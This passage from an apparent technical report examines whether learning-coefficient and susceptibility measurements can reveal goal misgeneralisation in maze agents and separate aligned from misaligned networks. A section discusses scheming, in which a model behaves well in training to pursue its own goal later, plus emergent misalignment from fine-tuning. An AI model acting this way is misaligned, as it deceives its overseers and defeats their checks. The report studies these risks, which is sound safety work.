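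A real agent might differ from this example because it has to locate the cheese before following it. Damaging the weights it uses to locate the cheese would reduce its return even in corner episodes, which could give it a higher coefficient than a corner-seeking agent. But any weights that matter only when the cheese is outside the corner would add nothing to the coefficient. Which effect is larger depends on how the network arranges the computation.

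Researchers could test this by taking existing agents that reached phase 3 at α = 0.6 and others trained at α = 0, and estimating every agent's LLC on corner episodes alone. Elliott and colleagues argue that it makes sense to estimate an agent's LLC at a different α from the one used in training, as long as both values lie strictly between 0 and 1. The set of optimal policies is larger at α = 0, but it includes the policies of both groups, so the theorem's second condition would hold for each policy if its regret is exactly zero. A consistent difference between the two groups would show that λ̂ contains information about the goal that regret doesn't.

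Even a little variety in the data would change the formula's prediction. If the coefficients differ by 203, the formula favours corner-seeking after 78 million episodes only if the cheese is placed at random in fewer than about one in 13,000 episodes. The timing shows that actual agents can keep a worse policy for far longer than the formula predicts.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to reduce misgeneralisation when such episodes are rare by using *minimax regret*, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The average regret of a corner-seeking agent at α = 0.0001 is only about 0.00006. But if the cheese is immediately to its right, an optimal agent earns 1 and this agent earns nothing, so its worst-case regret is 1 however small α is. They argue that minimising worst-case expected regret is necessary to prevent misgeneralisation under every possible change of distribution.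 In the free energy formula, their objective keeps the regret gap large without requiring any change to the coefficients. It can't help if the training environment can't produce an episode with the cheese outside the corner.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Elliott and colleagues' agents stopped pursuing the corner when it conflicted with the cheese often enough. An early goal can last much longer if later training doesn't penalise it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random 8 × 8 mazes. They then trained some of the agents to reach a different object in a second stage. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects of a pair in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

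The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of an agent's comparisons, and these scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the remaining comparisons, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage.

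To explain these results, Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, all features start at 0, learn at the same speed and don't affect each other, and the target is 1. Training on a red cross then raises red and cross to 0.5 each. If the agent first trains on a red diamond, red is already at 0.5 when training on the red cross begins. The red cross is then 0.5 short of the target, so red rises to 0.75 and cross to 0.25.

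| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The table reproduces the main patterns that Brown and Young observed. Old values persist, and a shared feature becomes stronger, which limits how much the agent learns to value new features. The order of training also matters when the two goals share a feature. Brown and Young's full model allows agents to learn features at different speeds and allows features to influence each other. With 57 parameters shared by 298 agents, it predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the comparisons that weren't near-ties.

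Brown and Young also measured the model's average prediction error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage scored 0.204, and one that used both stages but ignored their order scored 0.153. An agent's earlier goals therefore matter a good deal, but the order of those goals usually matters much less. The evidence comes from one architecture and one training algorithm, with a single agent for each training history.

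Brown and Young did not estimate the LLC, but their simplified model suggests that an estimate might miss some of an agent's preferences. The second-stage reward for finding a red cross depends only on the combined value of red and cross. The first three agents in the table have reached the target of 1 for that object, and the fourth has exceeded it. If we take the excess regret to be the squared distance from the target, the first three agents have the same coefficient of 1/2, although one of them also pursues blue objects and another strongly prefers red to crosses. Researchers could not tell these three apart using an LLC estimated only on second-stage mazes. To detect the leftover preference for blue, they would have to include blue objects in the data used for the estimate, and they could then also find the preference by watching where the agent goes.

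## Whether one number could separate aligned from misaligned objectives

Even if researchers knew the exact λ of every trained network, they couldn't use λ alone to sort aligned networks from misaligned ones. Networks with opposite goals can have the same λ, and when the values differ, either goal can have the lower one. λ could still be useful evidence when combined with other knowledge. The toy models and unattributed calculations below are this report's own.

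### Alignment depends on an intention

Whether a network is aligned depends on what someone wants from it, whereas λ depends only on the trained weights, the architecture and the loss on the training distribution. Suppose a maze agent goes to the corner because the cheese was always there in training. If its developers wanted it to find cheese, it is misaligned. A second team wants an agent that returns to a charging station in the corner, so they mark the station with cheese and train the same network on the same mazes with the same reward. The same weights, with the same λ, are aligned for this team. A rule such as "a λ below 200 means misaligned" would classify the network the same way for both teams and be wrong for one of them.

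The same argument applies to any quantity computed only from the weights and the training loss, and to any combination of such quantities.

Developers choose rewards and collect preference data to express what they want, so λ usually depends indirectly on their intentions. The argument therefore applies only when different intentions lead to the same training loss, as in goal misgeneralisation, where the intended goal and the proxy agree on the training data. Even then, λ could correlate with alignment if the intention is fixed. For example, a developer who always wants cheese-seekers might find that corner-seekers tend to have lower coefficients.

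*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the intended objective part of a formal theory. Ordinary "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory concerns how well a learner performs under one loss and one distribution of examples. The paper's extension, Aligned-PAC, uses a family of proxies, each with its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. A further rule combines performance across the proxies. The learner observes some of them and has to do well on the others, and the theory addresses how many it needs to observe. For a maze agent, one proxy might cover mazes with the cheese in the corner and another might cover mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The guarantees depend on how the family represents the intended objective and on assumptions that connect the observed proxies to the unobserved ones, and someone still has to specify meaningful requirements.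 In this framework, λ for one training distribution provides information about a single proxy.

### Different goals with the same coefficient

Two goals can also have exactly equal coefficients. Consider a small network with four weights and the output

f = ab·x₁ + cd·x₂

Each input passes through two weights in a row. Let x₁ be the feature that the developer wants the network to use, such as the direction of the cheese, and let x₂ be a proxy, such as the direction of the corner. In training, the two features are always equal, and the correct output equals both. If their mean square is 1, the squared loss is

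(ab + cd − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab + cd = 1. The derivatives of ab + cd with respect to a, b, c and d are b, a, d and c, which all vanish only when every weight is zero. That point is not in the zero-loss set, because ab + cd is 0 there. The zero-loss set is therefore a smooth three-dimensional surface. Near any point on it, the loss rises quadratically in one direction and stays flat along the surface, so λ is 1/2 at every point on the surface.

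| Solution | ab | cd | Output when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Proxy | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Even mixture | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Double the intended feature, minus the proxy | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1/2 |

The earlier maze agent, with one weight for each goal, had the same tie. The network with four weights shows that the tie can persist when each goal depends on a product of weights.

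The first two solutions share more than the same λ. Swapping a with c and b with d turns one into the other, leaves the training loss unchanged and preserves distances between weight settings, so the loss landscape has the same shape around both. They therefore have the same curvature and, at any sampler setting, the same average LLC estimate. They also have the same local volume if the initialisation treats all four weights alike.

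Larger networks can have similar symmetries. Suppose every maze has an exit in each upper corner, and each maze is as common as its mirror image. The developer wants the agent to use the left exit, but either exit earns a reward of 1 however long the agent takes. A convolutional network that always goes to the left exit becomes one that always goes to the right exit if its filters are flipped from left to right, the weights in any later layers are rearranged to match, and the outputs for "left" and "right" are swapped. Both networks have zero regret and the same λ.

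This requires an architecture that permits the reflection and a symmetric training distribution. Corner-seeking and cheese-seeking aren't mirror images of each other, so their coefficients may differ. But a single case where an aligned and a misaligned objective have exactly the same coefficient is enough to rule out a universal rule for determining alignment from λ alone.

### Different coefficients in either order

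If the coefficients do differ, someone still has to know which value goes with the intended goal. Let a model have three weights, x, y and z, and the excess loss

K = x²(y² + z²)

The loss is zero on the plane x = 0 and on the line y = z = 0. Near a typical point on the plane, y² + z² is roughly constant, so the loss behaves like x² and λ is 1/2. Near a typical point on the line, x² is roughly constant, so the loss behaves like y² + z² and λ is 1.

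A simple network with weights x, y and z outputs xy·s + xz·t on training inputs, where s and t are uncorrelated input features with mean square 1. The correct output is 0, so the mean squared error is x²(y² + z²), which is zero on the plane x = 0 and on the line y = z = 0. Outside training, two more features, p and q, can appear, and they add xp + yq to the output. On the plane, where λ = 1/2 at typical points, p has no effect on the output. On the line, where λ = 1 at typical points, q has no effect. The solution with λ = 1/2 is therefore aligned if the developer wants the network to ignore p, but the solution with λ = 1 is aligned if the developer wants it to ignore q.

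With 10,000 training examples, the difference of 1/2 gives posterior odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the plane, ignoring constants. The free energy formula predicts which solution a Bayesian learner favours, and the prediction does not depend on which solution the developer wanted.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a case in which more data eventually favours the aligned solution, because it is more complex and more accurate than the misaligned one. If the misaligned solution is instead the more complex one and fits the training data slightly better, more data favours misalignment.

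Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe both possibilities using description length in place of λ. They suppose that a learner minimises the total number of bits needed to describe a model and then the labels of N training examples. The part of this total that depends on the choice of model is

C + N·D

where C is the cost of describing the model and D is the average number of extra bits per label caused by its imperfect predictions. For example, suppose that a shortcut has C = 100 and D = 0.2, a robust solution has C = 1,000 and D = 0.05, and a solution that exploits every available clue has C = 10,000 and D = 0. The learner prefers the shortcut below 6,000 examples, the robust solution from 6,000 to 180,000, and the third solution above that. More data first helps the robust solution and later hurts it.

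To test this account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the handwritten digit in an image was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, and its colour was an easier but unreliable clue. A watermark in the rightmost column of pixels came from a different bank of patterns in each environment, so a network that memorised the patterns could infer the environment and predict more accurately. Marty and colleagues report that the networks moved between features in the order the compression account predicted. Using the shape is a more complex solution than using the colour, but a simpler one than memorising watermarks.

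The solution with the lower LLC estimate also varied across the earlier sections. It was the proxy goal in the maze, but often the general rule in the memorisation tasks.

### Whether misaligned goals are usually simpler

Even if these arguments are right, misaligned networks might usually have lower coefficients than aligned ones. λ would then work like an imperfect medical test. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 10% of networks are misaligned, and that a low λ occurs in 80% of those and in 20% of the aligned ones. A low λ then raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 31%. That would justify further tests, though most networks with a low λ would still be aligned. The existing comparisons cover too few kinds of network to provide measured percentages.

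Researchers have long disputed whether misaligned goals are simpler than aligned ones. Much of the dispute concerns *deceptive alignment*, or *scheming*, in which a model with a goal of its own behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 talk that a bias towards simplicity favours such models. An aligned model has to represent what people want, or at least how to find out, and this might be complicated. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, even a very simple one, and can use its knowledge of the world to work out that it should behave well for now. Hubinger also noted that this reasoning takes extra computation, so a bias towards fast computation would disfavour deceptive models.

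Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines this argument together with a *counting argument*. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form. If the space we draw from contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Here, many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while relatively few are aligned. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version, which spreads probability evenly over goals, from a "hazy" one, which treats the variety of goals that could lead to scheming only as a reason to consider it fairly likely. He gives the hazy version more credence, and thinks that a simpler goal may save little complexity.

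Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks should almost always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new examples than fit both. Yet networks often generalise well. They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no known reason to prefer one. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. They also doubt that an AI system has a fundamental goal separate from its behaviour. One response is that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers have developed methods to prevent it, and there may be no comparable methods for preventing scheming yet.

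The free energy formula offers a way to weigh the number of goals against their complexity. Suppose that there are N separate misaligned solutions, each with coefficient λ₁, and one aligned solution with coefficient λ₂. If all the losses are equal, the posterior odds of misalignment are about

N·n^(λ₂ − λ₁)

With a million training examples and a million misaligned solutions, the odds are even if each misaligned solution's coefficient is 1 higher than the aligned solution's. With 10⁶⁰ misaligned solutions, a difference of 10 makes the odds even. The number of goals is therefore weak evidence on its own, as Belrose and Pope argue. But the calculation doesn't show that misaligned goals have higher coefficients. If theirs are lower, they are favoured even when few. The calculation also leaves out constants, which could be large, and assumes Bayesian learning.

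λ also changes the simplicity argument. Many final goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training, so the weights that encode its particular goal could vary without affecting the training loss. Those weights would add nothing to λ. In an aligned model, altering the corresponding weights would change its behaviour in training and raise the loss. If 20 weights encode the goal and each normally contributes 1/2, they add 10 to the aligned model's λ and nothing to the schemer's.

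However, the schemer needs extra reasoning to get from its goal to good behaviour, and damage to that reasoning would raise the loss. If that reasoning takes more than 20 weights of the same kind, the schemer has the higher coefficient. A capable model might already use the same reasoning for other tasks, in which case the schemer would need few extra weights. With a million examples, a net difference of two such weights changes the odds by a factor of a million, so a small error in either count could reverse the conclusion.

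*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment on questions outside the training topic usually increased as the training loss fell. Its experiments included training the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial data. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce meaningfully different solutions. To compare coefficients at equal loss, researchers would need a well-behaved model that fits the same data as the misaligned one, and these runs didn't produce one.

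### Description length and the coefficient

People who call a goal simple often mean that it has a short description. Their arguments apply to λ only if goals with shorter descriptions also tend to have lower λ.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any probability distribution can be read as a preference for simplicity, because a code can give probable items short names. An item with probability 1/8, for example, gets a three-bit name. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) likewise argues that every predictor has a simplicity bias relative to some measure of description length, so identifying that bias only begins to explain why the predictor succeeds. The claim that corner-seeking is simpler than cheese-seeking is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the language.

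Even within one language, the length of the shortest description isn't the only reasonable measure of simplicity. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function can also be simple because many programs compute it. Suppose one function has a single program of 10 bits, while another has 16 programs of 12 bits each. If each program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ), the first function has total weight 2⁻¹⁰ and the second has 16·2⁻¹², or 2⁻⁸. The second is simpler by this measure, although its shortest program is longer. λ similarly depends on how many weight settings produce nearly the same result.

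λ does measure a kind of description length if the network itself is the description language. In the code constructed by Urdshals and colleagues, the λ·log n penalty is the length of the codeword that picks out one function from a finite set of candidates. A candidate gets a short codeword if the weight settings that nearly compute it fill a large share of weight space. If that share is 1/1,024, the codeword takes 10 bits. The codeword gets longer as the dataset grows, because the code then needs closer approximations, and fewer weight settings qualify.

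Urdshals and colleagues also relate λ to *quantisation*, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. Using a less formal argument, they estimate that keeping the rise in loss below ε requires about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

bits for each of the d weights. For ε = 1/16, this is 2 bits if λ = d/2 and half a bit if λ = d/8. They tested the relationship on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using the coarsest rounding that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Models with higher LLC estimates generally needed finer rounding, and over a large range of training checkpoints the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of about 0.98. This suggests that the estimates measure something real in large networks. But both quantities rose over those checkpoints, and a shared upward trend can produce a high correlation by itself. The result also doesn't compare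 models with different goals.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect λ to programs in general. The *Solomonoff distribution* M gives a string of data a probability by adding up 2^(−ℓ) for every program whose output begins with that string, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Data with many short programs are therefore probable. Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that imitates a Bayesian model. It chooses a region of weight space at random, narrows the region as it goes, and prints data drawn from the model at the region's centre. For every dataset, the probability of this output agrees with the Bayesian model's probability to within a factor of about 5.2. Because M includes this program, they can prove that

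−log M(data) ≤ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

when the multiplicity is 1. The remainder includes the cost of describing the model. With the loss and the model fixed, a low λ therefore guarantees a shorter description of the data.

The inequality doesn't hold in reverse. A short program can calculate the digits of π, but a small network trained to return the digit at a given position would probably have to memorise the digits, and its λ would grow with the number of digits. The λ in the theorem is also a property of the whole model, so the theorem doesn't compare the descriptions of two goals that the same network could learn.

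In *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025), λ depends on how a program works as well as on its length. The paper considers a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program from a tape and runs it. The machine may misread each symbol on the tape with some probability, and these probabilities play the role of weights. The loss measures how much the errors affect the output. If each symbol affects the output independently, the loss curves upwards in every direction and each symbol's probability of error adds 1/2 to λ. Murfet and Troiani argue that typical programs are far more degenerate, because errors in different symbols have related effects.

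They also show that error correction removes low-order terms from the loss, which limits how large λ can be. Suppose a program misreads one symbol with probability ε, and this makes its output wrong. The squared error is then ε², and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program instead reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. The squared error is then about 9ε⁴, and the symbol adds only 1/4 to λ.

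The vote requires extra code. If this code lengthens a program from 10 symbols to 14 without changing the function it computes, and the original symbols are protected but the new ones are not, λ still falls from 5 to 10/4 + 4/2 = 4.5.

A goal can also be much shorter to describe than the policy that achieves it. "Win at chess" takes three words, but a network that plays well needs a lot of structure. λ depends on the policy's weights, not on how long the goal takes to state.

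### Reference networks, alarms and separating data

λ could still be useful if researchers supply the missing information about the goal. They could compare a network with reference networks that they already know to be aligned or misaligned. The references would need to have the same architecture and similar training. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum all lowered the LLC estimates of ResNet18 image classifiers, even though most of the training losses fell to nearly zero. An unusual estimate could therefore reflect a different learning rate. Reference networks also represent only the kinds of misalignment that researchers have identified, and they can't help if the coefficients are exactly tied.

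Developers who change the training data to make a solution more complex, as in the bracket experiments, also have to decide which solution is undesirable. *Patterning* suggests that constraining the structure behind an undesirable solution might be easier than specifying good behaviour entirely through training data. Removing examples of an unwanted pattern may not work, because one pattern can be spread across many examples.

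Another option is to test the network's behaviour whenever λ changes. In the model with three weights, a move from the plane to the line would raise λ from 1/2 to 1. But in the model with four weights, a network could move gradually from the intended feature to the proxy along the zero-loss surface while λ stayed at 1/2. Changes in λ can also be false alarms, since the estimates for the cheese-seeking maze agents drifted down while their policy stayed almost the same.

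Researchers could instead measure λ on data where the goals lead to different behaviour. In the model with four weights, let x₁ and x₂ vary independently with mean 0 and mean square 1, and let x₁ be the correct output. The network that uses the intended feature then has a loss of 0 and the one that uses the proxy has a loss of 2, so the ordinary loss already separates them. The usual definition of λ also doesn't apply to the proxy network on these data, because that network is no longer at a minimum of the loss.

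λ would add more where researchers can collect such data but can't say what the correct outputs are. They could use each network's own outputs as the targets, as Furman and Lau did for unfinished checkpoints. Each network would then be at a minimum, and researchers could compare the coefficients without knowing the right answers. In this model, though, λ would be 1 for both networks, since each feature contributes 1/2. The tie would remain even on data where the networks behave differently.

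If few training examples distinguish the two features, the exact and estimated coefficients can differ substantially. The simpler model f = u·x₁ + v·x₂ uses only the intended feature, x₁, when u = 1 and v = 0. Suppose that x₁ is always the correct output, and that x₁ and x₂ are equal in 999 of every 1,000 training examples and independent in the remaining one. The exact λ is then 1, compared with 1/2 if the features were always equal. But at γ = 1, a perfect sampler would return 0.52 at nβ = 30 and 0.99 at nβ = 30,000. The estimate at nβ = 30 is so close to 1/2 that it would hardly show that the training data distinguish the two features.

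Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give a similar result for sequence models, including language models. They decompose the data distribution into patterns of different strengths, called *modes*. Under certain assumptions about how the network's gradients respond to these modes, LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data, so the estimates describe a simplified distribution without those modes. They compare the inverse temperature to a dial that sets the resolution. If only weak modes distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, an estimate at low resolution could miss the distinction even when the exact λ reflects it.

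## Whether component-level and data-level measures reveal more

Many researchers accept that a single λ is too coarse to identify what a network has learned, but expect to learn more from many related estimates. They estimate complexity for one part of the network at a time, or on selected data, and look for patterns in the results.

### Refined coefficients

A *refined LLC* restricts the ordinary one by weights or by data. To refine by weights, a researcher picks a component C, such as one layer, and freezes all other weights at their trained values. The sampler then moves only the weights in C, and the estimate is still nβ times the average rise in loss. To refine by data, the researcher computes the loss on a chosen distribution, such as computer code alone.

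Refined measures can distinguish agents that have the same regret and the same overall λ. Suppose a maze agent has one weight, a, that makes it follow the cheese and another, b, that makes it head for the corner. The cheese is always in the corner, and the excess regret is (a³ + b³ − 1)². Both agents in the table have zero regret and an overall λ of 1/2.

| Agent | a | b | λ | Refined λ for a | Refined λ for b |
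|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Corner-seeking | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

With b frozen at 1, the corner-seeking agent's excess regret is a⁶, which is very flat around a = 0, so the refined λ for a is 1/6. The refined values show which weight each agent relies on, but only to someone who already knows that a responds to the cheese. They also depend on how the network uses its weights. If the excess regret were (a + b − 1)², all four refined values would be 1/2 and the tie would remain. The refined values are also not shares of a total, since they add up to 2/3 in the table and to 1 in the second case, although λ is 1/2 in both.

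Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) introduced these measures in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They studied a small language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text. They tracked the refined LLCs through training and found that the heads gradually took on distinct roles and specialised in different kinds of data. This was an early demonstration, and the roles concerned text prediction, not goals.

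### How susceptibilities work

A refined LLC describes a component on one distribution, while a susceptibility describes how that component responds when the distribution shifts slightly. Baker and colleagues introduced susceptibilities for language models in 2025, and *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended them to the maze agent.

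Suppose a small fraction h of the training episodes is replaced by episodes that begin in one particular state s. If G is the original regret and G_s is the regret from s alone, the new regret is G + h·(G_s − G). Let O_C be the excess regret when only component C varies. The susceptibility of C to s is

χ_C(s) = (1/nβ)·(d/dh) E[O_C] = −Cov(O_C, G_s − G)

with the derivative taken at h = 0 and the covariance taken over the sampler's distribution.

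The covariance appears because the shift multiplies the density of each draw by e^(−nβh(G_s − G)), before normalisation. Draws in which the agent does especially badly from s become rarer. If those draws also have high excess regret, the average excess regret falls and the susceptibility is negative. The susceptibility is positive if the agent instead does less badly from s than from other states in the draws with high excess regret. One set of samples from the original distribution is therefore enough to predict the response to many shifts.

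For example, suppose the whole network varies and the sampler visits two weight settings equally often. One has an excess regret of 0.1 and G_s − G = 0, and the other has an excess regret of 0.3 and G_s − G = 0.4. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. At nβ = 10, replacing 1% of episodes with ones from s changes the average excess regret by 10 × 0.01 × (−0.02) = −0.002, from 0.200 to 0.198.

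Since nβ times the average of O_C is the refined LLC estimate, Elliott and colleagues read a positive susceptibility as a sign that more episodes from s would make the component more complex. They add that the exact λ usually stays constant under small shifts, so susceptibilities describe the landscape at a finite temperature. The susceptibility formula also still uses the original regret after the shift. If the excess regret is w² on average and 2w² on episodes from s, λ is 1/2 for every mixture of the two, yet the formula gives a negative susceptibility. It is therefore safer to use susceptibilities to characterize how a component responds than to read them as literal changes in λ.

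For a single component, the researchers need two chains, one that moves only C and one that moves all the weights. The estimate is

(average of O_C)·(average of G_s − G over the full chain) − (average of O_C·(G_s − G))

where the averages without a label come from the chain that moves only C. A state that suffers more than others when noise disturbs the whole network therefore tends to have a positive susceptibility.

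### The maze agent's starting states

Elliott and colleagues divided the maze agent into six components: three blocks of convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and a final layer that scores the four moves. They estimated each component's susceptibility to each of the 14,520 starting states and sorted the states into eight groups by the mouse's position relative to the cheese. "Right" means the mouse starts directly to the right of the cheese, and "Down-Right" means it starts below and to the right.

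The main experiments used the same settings as the earlier LLC estimates, with the cheese placed at random in 60% of episodes. The table gives the typical spread of the susceptibilities in ten training runs.

| Point in training | Spread | Groups that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, up or left at random | 0.00035 | Right, Down-Right, Down |
| Phase 2, to the corner | 0.0031 | Right, Down-Right, Down |
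| Start of phase 3, to the cheese | 0.0119 | The other five groups |
| End of phase 3 | 0.0022 | The groups begin to merge |

An agent that moves only up and left can reach the cheese from three states: Right, Down-Right and Down. In phase 1, the agent ignores what it sees, and the last two layers account for most of the refined LLC. In phase 2, the agent has to notice cheese on its way to the corner, and the convolutional blocks, which process the image of the maze, account for most of it instead. Here the refined LLCs indicate where in the network the new complexity lies, which the single LLC did not.

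At the start of phase 3, the agent goes to the cheese from everywhere, yet its states still fall into two clusters. The five groups of states where corner-seeking had failed have large positive susceptibilities, while those of the three groups where it had worked stay near zero or negative. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simpler routine from phase 2 for the easy states and adds a more complex one for the others. The agent's behaviour is nearly optimal for reaching the cheese, so the clusters don't show that it still has a goal of reaching the corner.

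Some states in phase 1 also had unexpectedly large susceptibilities. In 20 of the 14,520 arrangements, the cheese is next to the top left corner and the mouse starts along a wall that leads it into the corner. The phase 1 agent earns no reward from these states, but their susceptibilities were about four times as large as those of other unrewarded states. One likely reason is that the agent ends up one step from the cheese, so a small change in its behaviour would earn the reward.

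The researchers tested whether these states matter by removing them from training, which affects fewer than one in 1,000 episodes. As a control, they trained another group of agents without the mirror-image states near the opposite corner.

| Training data | Runs | In phase 3 by step 5,000 | In phase 3 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Control states removed | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
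| Selected states removed | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

This is good evidence that the selected states help agents move on from corner-seeking. It is also the study's clearest example of a measurement revealing something not visible in the phase 1 policy, which ignores its input. But the control states don't leave the agent beside the cheese, so the experiment can't show whether the susceptibilities identified anything beyond a reward that is easy to reach.

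### Checks on what the clusters mean

A cluster could be an artefact of the sampler. To check this, Elliott and colleagues used *activation steering*, which changes a network's internal signals while it runs. They recorded a layer's signals for a maze, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded them again. They added a growing multiple of the difference to the original signals until the agent stopped choosing the move towards the cheese. A multiple of 1 replaces the original signals with those for the moved cheese.

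The researchers first did this with agents trained on uniformly random cheese positions, where no direction has an advantage. Even so, about 79% of 101 agents had one or two *distinguished* directions, whose susceptibilities were clearly lower than those of the diagonal groups. These directions varied between agents and depended mainly on the random starting weights. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different random episodes, the same direction was distinguished.

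Distinguished directions were harder to steer. In the second fully connected layer, the agent tolerated a steering multiple that was 0.076 higher on average, and the difference was positive in 76% of 79 runs. The difference was similar in the two preceding components, absent in the second convolutional block, and slightly reversed in the first. So the clusters correspond to a real difference in how the network computes in some layers.

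Training data could also determine which direction stood out. Under uniform training, Right was the only distinguished direction in around 15% of runs. This rose to 60 of 100 runs when 20% of the uniform data was replaced with episodes in which the mouse began directly to the right of the cheese, and to 77 of 100 when 30% was replaced.

Another check compared susceptibilities with the average regret in each direction while the sampler disturbed the whole network. Early in phase 3, their rank correlation was 0.87 for agents trained with 60% random cheese positions. They agree partly because the average regret is one of the factors in the susceptibility estimate. Using separate chains removes shared random error but not this overlap.

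The steering results also showed a difference that susceptibilities sometimes missed: among agents trained with 50% random cheese positions, Right and Down were harder to steer than Left and Up. The average difference was 0.25 when the susceptibilities distinguished the two pairs and 0.17 when they didn't. Elliott and colleagues then tried to predict the steering thresholds of 64 such agents at the start of phase 3. Whether a direction was in the Right–Down pair explained about 25% of the variation, and adding susceptibilities raised this to 28%. Susceptibilities therefore added little to what could be predicted from the fact that corner-seeking agents move up and left.

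### Traces of earlier phases

If an agent's network kept a routine from an earlier corner-seeking phase, susceptibilities might reveal that phase even after the agent's behaviour had changed. This would matter for goals, since the old routine might return in new situations. Elliott and colleagues tested the idea on 104 agents, trained with 50% random cheese positions and a discount rate of 0.99. Of these, 79 passed through the corner-seeking phase and 25 skipped it.

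At the end of training, the two groups differed. Agents that had spent longer in phase 2 had lower susceptibilities for Down-Right than for the other diagonals (the rank correlation was −0.37). But these agents had also entered phase 3 later, which left their clusters less time to merge. When the researchers compared every agent 6,000 steps after it entered phase 3, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, and the correlation weakened to −0.22.

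At the start of phase 3, steering produced a larger Right–Down advantage in agents that had skipped corner-seeking (0.19) than in those that had gone through it (0.11), the opposite of what a leftover routine would suggest. The researchers leave open whether phase 3 quickly erases an old routine or the clusters are just a temporary effect of a recent transition. The susceptibilities mainly reflected when an agent had changed its policy, which doesn't show that the agent kept its former goal.

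### Reorganisation under a fixed policy

Susceptibilities add some detail to the earlier finding that λ̂ drifts down while the agent keeps going to the cheese. λ̂ fell during phase 3 in 87 of 88 runs across three training distributions. In the runs with 60% random cheese positions, the median final estimate was 36% of the first one in that phase. The clusters moved closer together, and the average regrets for different directions became more alike. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network gradually merging separate routines into a simpler one.

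The evidence for merging is mixed. The trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature, fell in only 19 of 30 runs with 60% random positions. Resistance to steering also remained uneven across directions. Among the uniformly trained agents, the number with a distinguished direction fell from 80 of 101 early in phase 3 to 2 of 97 at the end, but the directions that had stood out early were still harder to steer at the end, by 0.127. The network apparently still treated those directions differently after the susceptibilities stopped showing a difference.

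A simpler explanation, that the agent just becomes more decisive without merging any routines, could account for much of the decline in susceptibilities. A susceptibility is built from products of two regrets, so if every rise in regret shrinks to 36% of its former size, susceptibilities should shrink to about 13%, or by a factor of 7.7. The observed factor averaged 7.1, in a smaller set of runs. The researchers list a proportional decline of all the measures as one of three explanations that their data can't distinguish.

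### Speeding up and delaying a circuit

The language-model experiment in *Patterning* moved from measuring structure to changing it. It targeted the *induction circuit*, the word-copying circuit described earlier, which several attention heads form together. It used the same kind of 3-million-parameter network that Wang and colleagues had used to study attention heads.

For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a large sample of text, the researchers estimated the susceptibilities of all 16 heads. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the measurements vary most. The first component accounted for about 96% of the variation. The second accounted for only 2%, but it separated tokens that repeat an earlier sequence from other tokens, and the heads of the induction circuit from other heads.

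The researchers trained new models, giving tokens with strongly negative values on the second component more or less weight in the loss. They trained four models at each weight.

| Weight on the selected tokens | Effect on the circuit |
|---|---|
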